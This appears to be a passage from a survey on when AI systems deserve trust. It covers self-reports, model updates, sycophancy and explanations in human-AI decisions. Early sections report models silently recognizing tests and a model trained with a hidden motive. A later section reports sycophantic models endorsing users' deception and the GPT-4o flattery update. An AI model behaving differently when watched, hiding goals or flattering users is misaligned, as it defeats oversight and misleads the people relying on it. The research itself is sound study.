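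According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the texts indicated that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of destructive coding actions, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test in its output. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic. The signs of recognition stayed the same or became less frequent. They treat the percentages as useful for comparing tests, not as estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested.

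The main weakness is that the texts also make false claims about what the model has just read, at a substantial rate that further training did not reduce. General themes are more reliable than details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean royal records might name a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the passage are more likely to be true. A reader can catch mistakes about the passage by checking it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, so the researchers look for confirmation from other methods.

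The copy that writes the text might also infer more than the activations contain. It was first trained on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this introduces unknown biases. The method also generates hundreds of words for each small piece of text it examines, so it is impractical to apply to every part of a long conversation.

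Even imperfect readings can help an investigator. In one exercise, Anthropic gave an automated investigator a model trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the investigator identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the texts and in less than 3% without them. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Anthropic was running monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use, but that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

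### When a report can support trust

A true report can still give a user no good reason for trust, because a false one might look the same. Lindsey's results show that a report's reliability depends heavily on what the model reports. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and never gives a false alarm, and researchers run 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. All 20 of its reports of an injection would be true, but 80 of its 180 reports of no injection would be false.

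| | Reports an injection | Reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 20 | 80 |
| No injection | 0 | 100 |

Every report of an injection is true, but 80 of the 180 denials, or 44%, are false. Positive reports can also be unreliable when tampering is rare, because a hundred trials without a false alarm cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. If tampering occurred in only one of every 1,000 conversations, a model with that rate would raise about 50 false alarms for each correct report.

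Written reasoning has a similar imbalance. A mention of a misleading shortcut is useful evidence that the model used it, but reasoning that mentions no shortcut deserves little extra trust. Suppose a shortcut determines 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in only 10 of those cases. The shortcut then also determines 30 of the 90 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it. A user who finds no mention should lower their estimate that the model used the shortcut only from 40% to 33%.

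Users cannot discover these rates by talking to a model. Someone has to plant a concept, a preference or a hint whose effect they know, and count how often the model reports it correctly. Trust in a model's reports is therefore extrinsic in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it rests on how the reports performed in tests, even when they are about the model's reasoning. A good result for planted preferences about flats would not show that the model can explain how it reached a medical diagnosis.

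A model's self-reports are most valuable when it has privileged access, meaning that outsiders cannot easily get the same information, but those reports are also the hardest to check. Researchers can still check a sample of them with resource-intensive methods such as translating the model's activations. The sample should include reports from ordinary use as well as from tests, because a model that recognizes tests may report differently during them.

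## Adaptivity, from learning after mistakes to silent updates

Galois' view that people trust one another because they are teachable assumes that people retain what they are taught. In machine learning, "adaptivity" can mean that a chatbot takes a correction into account for the rest of a conversation, or that a developer trains an existing model further on new data or replaces it with another version.

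### How a correction takes effect

When a user tells a chatbot that a recipe can't contain nuts, the correction becomes part of the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. The correction works immediately but disappears when the session ends. Some products save notes and insert them into later conversations, which helps that user if the software picks the right note but doesn't fix the mistake for anyone else.

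Further training does change the weights. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes training before release from continual learning after it. Continual learning is useful when a developer has too little data at the start or when conditions change. It doesn't always need explicit feedback. Search engines, for example, learn from which results people click. But a system that learns from behaviour can learn mistakes, as when doctors accept a wrong diagnosis and the system treats their acceptance as confirmation.

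New training can also erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the ability to do the first.

Forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a model has two weights and calculates its answer as w1x1 + w2x2. In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. In the new task, x1 is 1, x2 is 0 and the right answer is 3.

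| Stage | w1 | w2 | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new task only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both tasks | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The model could do both tasks, but fitting examples of the new task doesn't require changing w2. Mixing in examples of the old task solves the problem if the developer still has them, but in medicine, privacy rules may prevent developers from keeping them. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) proposes another remedy, penalizing changes to weights that mattered for the old task. In this example, the penalty would leave w1 between 1 and 3, so the model would do both tasks imperfectly. Large networks have more weights, so they can more easily learn a new task without getting worse at old ones.

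In the third process, a new version may come from different data and training methods rather than from a correction to the old version, so it may get questions wrong that the old version got right.

A novice driver who nearly hits a pedestrian may need only that one scare to learn to be more careful. People sometimes forget and repeat mistakes, but the lesson usually lasts and applies at other crossings, and it rarely makes the driver worse at something else, such as parking. Correcting a model in a chat is just as quick, but the effect is temporary. Further training has a lasting effect, but it usually takes many examples and may make the model worse at other tasks. A single repair can reach every copy of a model, whereas an instructor has to correct each novice separately. But repairs can fail, as when Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after earlier fixes.

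### Visible improvement and the word "learning"

People doubt that algorithms learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told participants that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged 80% of personality traits correctly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the algorithm less.

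Berger and colleagues tested whether watching an algorithm improve would make people rely on it more. They asked 452 Americans to forecast the number of calls to a call centre, using details such as the day of the week and recent sales. After eight practice rounds, participants did a final round that affected their pay. They made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then revise their own. Some had seen the adviser's forecasts and the true results during practice. One kind of adviser had errors of about 5% or 6% throughout, while the other's errors fell from 12% to 4.5%. The table shows the weight of advice, or how far people moved from their own forecast towards the adviser's.

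| Adviser | "Industry expert" | "Prediction software" |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen during practice | 58% | 75% |
| Seen, with steady errors | 64% | 40% |
| Seen, with shrinking errors | 55% | 64% |

People relied much less on software after watching it make steady errors, but visible improvement offset most of that loss. The improving software had a slightly worse average error over the eight rounds (6.3% compared with 5.5%), so its overall record doesn't explain the difference. Its recent record might, because its error averaged about 4.8% in the last four rounds. People deciding about a ninth forecast had good reason to give those rounds more weight, so some of the added reliance was sensible.

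Reich and colleagues told people about an algorithm's improvement instead of letting them experience it. They asked 300 people whether a psychologist or an algorithm should judge someone's personality, with a possible bonus for choosing the more accurate one. Only 27% chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. The share was 51% when they learned that it had been right 80% of the time, and 66% when they saw accuracy of 60% in the first three months, 70% in the first six and 80% in the first year. Showing people a record thus made more difference than showing them that it had improved.

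The improving record may also have made the algorithm seem better. If the number of cases was the same each month, those averages mean accuracy reached 90% in the second half of the year. A later experiment on choosing art avoided this problem by comparing a steady 65% success rate with one that had risen from 55% to 65%. On a scale from 0 (prefer a human curator) to 100 (prefer the algorithm), improvement raised the average rating only from 41 to 48.

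The word "learning" can have a similar effect without any evidence of improvement. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people to estimate the quality of an artwork or let a program do it. When the researchers called the program an "algorithm", 44% handed over the task, compared with 67% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm". *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 participants in which a "learning" label increased the use of algorithms for financial and medical tasks. Once the advice reached a certain quality, further improvement increased the use of labelled algorithms more than that of unlabelled ones, so the label may make people more responsive to real improvement.

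Still, a label is easy to add, and trust based on the label would remain even if the system stopped improving. The term "machine learning" is especially misleading here because it describes how a developer built a system, and many such systems stop learning before release.

Improvement doesn't always appeal to people either. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, showed people an early and a recent tattoo by a human artist or an AI. Participants preferred consistently good work to work that had improved to the same standard, whether the artist was a human or an AI. In a second experiment, which used performance graphs for jobs in sales, law, logistics and tattoo design, people preferred humans to AI when performance was constant, but not when it was improving. The results may differ because a poor early tattoo is more vivid than a low point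 on a graph.

### When a better version makes decisions worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. She may now make worse decisions about them because she still trusts the program's predictions for them.

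Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with backward compatibility, a term from software engineering:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85% but one in ten previously correct answers becomes wrong, the score is 0.9.

| Out of 100 cases | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
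|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

This isn't an unusually bad update. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, compatibility would be only 0.85.

The effect on users depends on what they had learned about the old version. Suppose one user knows exactly which 20 cases it gets wrong and decides those herself, with 60% accuracy.

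| User | Right before the update | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 80 | 85 |
| Knows the old version's errors and keeps her habits | 80 + 12 = 92 | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| Learns the new version's errors | – | 85 + 9 = 94 |

The careless user gains 5 correct decisions, while the careful one loses 8 and does worse than if she had followed the program blindly. She can recover by learning the new pattern, but first she has to notice the change.

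Bansal and colleagues found this kind of harm in a game in which an AI called Marvin classified objects as defective or not. Players could accept its advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or decline it and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. Players could profit only by learning where it failed, for example on blue squares.

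Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. Their scores improved if the update was compatible with what they had learned, for example by limiting the errors to small blue squares. But players whose update introduced new kinds of error scored lower than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. The game let the researchers control exactly what players could learn, but errors in real systems rarely follow such a simple pattern.

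Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, then trained replacements on 5,000. The replacements were better overall at predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. Developers can improve it by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

training loss = ordinary loss on all cases + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

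If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as the same error on a case it got wrong. In the tests, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility could require losing more.

### Updates to language models

Language models also get questions wrong after an update that they had answered correctly before. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main comparisons. Yet on one set of programming problems, each newer model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey.

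Low confidence in the new version's answer gives only limited warning of such losses. On multiple-choice questions the old version had answered correctly, confidence separated new errors from preserved answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But outside a test, nobody knows which answers the old version got right. Across all questions, the AUC fell to about 0.6, because low confidence also occurs on questions that both versions get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. This restored some lost answers but also discarded some of the new version's improvements, and only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain.

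The same update can help one use and harm another. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well passages answered search queries, keeping each set of instructions fixed while changing the model version. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. Gemini Flash Lite improved overall between versions 3.1 and 3.5, but it got 5.7% of the grades it had previously got right wrong. Random variation probably doesn't explain changes as large as GPT's, because repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models barely differed. Human grades aren't a perfect standard, but a company that had checked its grading system against them would have to check it again after such an update.

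Users are least protected from updates when they rely on behaviour they never asked for, because they have little reason to test for it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined how updates affect requirements that users may not write into their instructions. Performance declined in 22.9% of the cases tested, and large declines were almost twice as common for unwritten requirements as for written ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim.

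### Apologies and promises

A system can also try to repair trust through what it says after a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between two apologies. People generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. But they favoured sympathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman because of her sex, and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

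The study measured which apology people liked, not whether they relied on the chatbot afterwards, and every apology came with a successful correction. Ashktorab and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which apologizing made robots more likable, while adding a plan to fix the error made them seem more capable. Accepting responsibility generally preserved trust better than shifting blame, although one study found that machine-like agents did better by blaming their surroundings.

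Trust becomes harder to repair when the failures continue. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

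Trust can sometimes recover without any repair. Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, programmed robots to make deliberate mistakes while feeding people or wiping shaving cream off their legs. Among ten younger adults, trust in the washing robot fell after the first errors and then recovered, although the errors continued. Trust in the feeding robot stayed lower. Nine older adults, who tried only the feeding robot, showed no significant change in trust, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed one. They also tended to judge the robot by its cost or by whether such care was acceptable, neither of which its mistakes affected. Getting used to a robot's errors may be reasonable when they are harmless, but recovered trust isn't evidence that the robot has improved.

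A promise to improve gives a user reason to trust a system only if something will make the improvement happen. A full apology between people includes a commitment to change, but a chatbot that promises never to repeat a mistake usually can't keep that promise beyond the conversation unless the product stores the correction or the developer trains on it. An explanation of the mistake can give the user more reason for trust than a promise if it is accurate and helps them anticipate the next error.

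### Adapting to please the user

Adaptation can make people like a system more while making it less trustworthy. For example, training a model on people's ratings can make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This can happen because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Before release, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly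 off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how sycophancy affects users. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deception or other harmful behaviour. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. A developer that trained a model on those preferences would reward the behaviour that misled people.

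Sycophancy also complicates the idea that teachability earns trust, because giving in to a user can look like learning. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues disputed chatbots' answers to maths and medical questions. The chatbots changed a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 15%, so about a quarter of the changes were for the worse. The chatbots are now old, but the test is useful because a teachable system should change its answer when the user is right and keep it when the user is wrong.

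### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have to allow software to improve without letting every change through. In the United States, a maker normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets makers have certain changes reviewed in advance, as part of what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The agency's final guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

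- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays so that it works with new scanners.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against set criteria and releasing the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the maker will control the risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need review. The plan can cover updates that are automatic or installed by the manufacturer, and they can apply to every device or only to those at a particular hospital. The guidance recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may alter its performance.

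How well a plan protects users depends on its criteria. A plan that required only higher average accuracy would approve the update from 80% to 85% in the earlier example, despite the eight new errors. A maker could also set a minimum for backward compatibility and tell doctors which kinds of case the system now handles less reliably.

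## What explanations do to people's reliance

A doctor who has learned which patients a program misjudges may have to learn this again after an update. If the program gave a reason with each answer, she might recognize a bad answer the first time she saw one. Much research on explainable AI rests on the hope that people will follow advice when the reasons for it are good and reject it when they are bad.

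Designers can show users several things:

- A simple model that is short enough to read, such as a price formula with two terms.
- Highlights on the words, parts of a picture or patient details that counted most towards an answer.
- Examples, such as the training cases that most influenced the answer.
- Reasons in ordinary sentences, written by the model or by an expert.
- Links to sources.
- The reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers.

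Only the first of these shows the model itself. Highlights, written reasons and reasoning text describe a process that users can't see, so the description may be wrong. A link to a source reveals nothing about the model, but it lets the user check the answer.

### How LIME produces an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known ways to produce highlights. Their method, LIME, works on any model because it only needs to run the model, not look inside it. To explain why a model called a film review positive, LIME takes these steps:

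- It makes thousands of copies of the review, each with some of the words deleted at random. For a photograph, it greys out patches instead.
- It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
- It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
- It picks a limited number of words, such as ten, and finds the points for each word that best reproduce the model's scores when added up.
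- It highlights those words, with one colour for points in favour of the answer and another for points against.

The fourth step minimizes this error:

error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the score from adding up the points, and π(z) is that copy's weight. The simple sum has to match the model only for texts close to this review, much as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight.

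Sometimes it doesn't match even there. Suppose the review is just "not bad", and all four possible versions have equal weight.

| Words kept | Model's score for "positive" | Best simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 0.3, adds 0.3 for "not" and adds nothing for "bad". "Bad" raises the model's score by 0.4 after "not" and lowers it by 0.4 without "not", and a method that allows one number per word averages these effects to zero. The explanation would therefore highlight only "not", although deleting "bad" halves the model's score.

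Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest telling users how well the sum fits. They also note that highlighted patches can't explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. When they tested LIME on models simple enough that the right explanation was known, it found more than 90% of the features that mattered.

Nobody has an answer key for checking explanations of a large network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two substitutes: a single method should give consistent explanations for related cases, and different methods should agree with each other. They accept that several methods can agree and still be wrong. A perfectly faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, which no one could take in, so every usable explanation leaves something out, and users can't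 see what. They can judge whether the highlighted words make sense, but that judgment depends on what they know about films rather than on what the model did.

Explanations can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's highlights, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Nobody saw a good model, though, so the experiment didn't test whether the highlights would also reduce trust in a good one.

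Another of their experiments did include a better model. Two programs classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism. The first got 94% right on posts from the newsgroups it had learned from but only 57% on ordinary web pages, because it relied on clues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The second had learned from cleaned-up posts and got 89% right on the newsgroup posts and 69% on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared the highlighted words usually picked the second program for real use, even though the first had scored higher on the newsgroup posts.

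### Readable models and missed mistakes

Those participants were inspecting a model to decide whether it was fit for use, but most users get one answer at a time and must decide whether to accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied the second situation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people.

In the first, 1,250 Americans estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had a model's help and a fifth had none. The four groups saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. After ten practice rounds, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

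The last two apartments were odd. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced both apartments far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. On the ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model less than people who couldn't. On the one with two bathrooms, people who had no model gave the most accurate estimates, and those who could see how the model worked gave the least accurate. A second experiment, with 750 new people and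 prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

This probably happened because participants were focusing on the formula instead of the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that pointed out an apartment's unusual layout but didn't explain the model, and the harm from showing the formula almost disappeared.

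The participants were laypeople, and in the first two experiments they received a flat fee, so a bad estimate didn't reduce their pay. A property dealer might have noticed the third bathroom. But the experiments tested people's understanding of how a model works separately from their ability to notice when it is wrong, and only their understanding improved.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

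Many experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* re-examined several of them and found that the AI alone would nearly always have done better than the person and the AI together.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income group | 65% | 75% | 73% |
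| Judging the nutrients in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge which answers to believe. On yes-or-no questions, for example, an explanation might raise the share of right advice people follow from 70% to 80%, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 50% to 60%.

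| | AI right on 80 of 100 | AI right on 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without explanations | 56 + 10 = 66 | 35 + 25 = 60 |
| Correct decisions with explanations | 64 + 8 = 72 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

The same explanation looks helpful in the first column and useless in the second. In both, it has only made people more compliant.

Bansal and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's decisions when the AI is about as accurate as they are. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words or written reasons, which came from the AI or from human experts. Explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy over showing confidence alone. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it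 when the AI was wrong.

In a pilot with beer reviews, this effect was weaker when the highlights covered the evidence for both possible answers. If only the praise in a review's first sentence is highlighted, a reader may never reach the complaint in the last one. Bansal and colleagues then designed explanations that supported one answer when the AI was confident and both when it wasn't, but these did not significantly improve decisions either. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the admission-test task and found that nearly all the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases; more agreement across the board doesn't reduce that loss.

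### Explanations compared with a track record

People can also judge an adviser by how its earlier advice turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of this feedback and of explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely each of ten speed-dating couples was to want a second date, then saw a model's estimate and revised their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model's estimates, either overall or, using LIME, for that couple. Half the groups learned after each answer whether the couple had matched.

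Learning the outcomes increased the weight people gave the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimated effects of the charts ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, and only one was statistically significant. The estimates also depended on how the researchers treated cases in which the person and the model already nearly agreed. All four were positive, so charts may increase reliance slightly, but the charts had no detectable effect on accuracy.

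The track record did not reliably help either, and clearly improved accuracy in only one of the two experiments. This was partly because it made people erratic. The share of answers that went beyond the model's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. If participants followed the model and saw it do worse than their own first guess, they tended to go against it the next time it gave advice. Ten couples are too few to judge how good a model is, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 60% estimate was sensible.

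Meta-analyses have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) had also found that people performed no better with explanations than with the AI's answers alone. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), however, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. If explanations raise trust without improving decisions, much of the extra trust is probably unwarranted.

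### Counting claims about transparency and trust

The link between transparency and trust also looks weaker in experiments than in other research. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. The most common cause-and-effect claim concerned transparency and trust, with 121 claims from 116 papers. Almost all of these claims came from two kinds of study.

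| Kind of study | Claims | Trust rose | Trust fell | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 103 | 94 | 7 | 2 |
| Controlled experiment | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Among claims from uncontrolled observation, 91% were that transparency raised trust, compared with 57% of claims from experiments. One possible reason is that a survey may ask the same people to rate a system's transparency and their trust in it, and someone who already likes the system may rate both highly. An experiment that gives an explanation to a randomly chosen half of the participants rules this out.

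The percentages are shares of published claims, so they don't measure how much trust rose. A tiny increase detected in a trial of 2,000 people counts as one rise, while a larger but statistically uncertain increase in a trial of 40 people counts as one null result. There are only fourteen claims, several can come from the same paper, and researchers may be less likely to publish null results. Still, if transparency had no effect on trust, the experiments should have produced some decreases as well as increases, and they produced no decreases. A small positive effect fits the table better than a large one or none.

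Summarizing a study as "rose", "fell" or "no effect" can hide its main result. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people explored data with four levels of transparency. Transparency did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the system's suggestions. But they used more of the suggestions in the harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate. In a study by Ngo, more transparency raised people's intention to use a system up to a point, then lowered it.

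### When checking is cheap

Some explanations do help people reject bad advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. If a program solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. But if a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and highlights two earlier arrests, the user learns which facts the program used and still can't tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld think most decisions people make with AI are like the second case, so better explanations would not help much.

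They also question how experimenters score reliance. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and nothing distinguishes the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The person's best strategy is to always follow the AI. Experimenters who count every wrong answer the person accepts as overreliance would then find it in 20% of cases, although the person could not have chosen better.

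Checking an AI's answer takes effort, even where it is possible. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the likely gain. If an AI is wrong in one case out of five and a correct answer pays 10 cents, checking is worth 2 cents on average, and people will skip it if the effort seems greater than that. An explanation can't change that decision if reading it takes as long as doing the task.

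In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on a simulated AI that helped people solve mazes. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy to solve unaided, but they reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation offered a much quicker way to check the AI's answer. Explanations that were harder to understand helped less, and larger rewards for correct answers made people rely less on wrong advice. These findings may account for some of the disappointing results elsewhere. For example, highlighting words in a short beer review saves almost no work, because the reader still has to read the review to know whether the highlights are misleading.

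Specialists may be able to check explanations that laypeople can't. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study in which twelve medical experts assessed a system's suggestions for treating diseases with existing drugs. Explanations made the experts more accurate and more confident. They also took longer, apparently because they were comparing the explanations with what they knew. This suggests that they used the explanations for checking rather than for reassurance, though twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion.

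### Reasons, sources and warnings from chatbots

A chatbot can easily write a fluent reason for any answer, which increases the danger. In the experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. According to Blanchard and colleagues, they also made the answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. Sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

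A link to a source helps only if someone opens it and the source is relevant to the claim. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Another option is to give people arguments for and against a claim. Si and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers check factual claims with ChatGPT or a search engine. Using ChatGPT's explanations was faster than searching and led to similar accuracy overall, but people tended to believe explanations that were wrong. When ChatGPT gave arguments for and against each claim, people relied on its mistakes less, though they did no better than with the search engine. The model is old, but the result resembles that of Bansal and colleagues' pilot.

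Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered questions from the law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The advice came with one of these changes:

- a disclaimer that it might be wrong
- highlights on the parts the model was unsure of
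- reasoning that implied the answer without stating it, so that participants had to work it out

The changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model.

Showing users a model's reasoning text has mixed effects for similar reasons. In *HoT*, Tin Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had a model mark the facts in its reasoning that came from the question, and gave people limited time to judge its answers. The marks helped people recognize correct answers but made them more likely to accept wrong ones. The marked facts may have been accurate even when the conclusion didn't follow, and a hurried reader could take the marks as a sign that someone had already checked.

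The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people spot errors. In an experiment by Runtao Zhou and colleagues (2025), 125 people looked for errors in a language model's step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They detected errors 73.5% of the time when the steps appeared as ordinary text and 85.6% when they could explore the steps as an interactive diagram. Maths is a favourable case for this kind of checking because readers can work out the right answer to each step.

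These studies used fairly short solutions, while a current model's reasoning can run to many pages, so checking it may take longer than doing the task. The reasoning may also omit what determined the answer, as earlier experiments with hints showed, and readers can't find such an omission by checking the text for errors like a wrong sum.

### Whether trust needs visible reasoning

If explanations seldom improve decisions, perhaps people don't need them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about this. Jacovi and colleagues hold that either visible reasoning or observed behaviour can warrant trust. Some writers think visible reasoning is necessary, while others think observed behaviour is enough.

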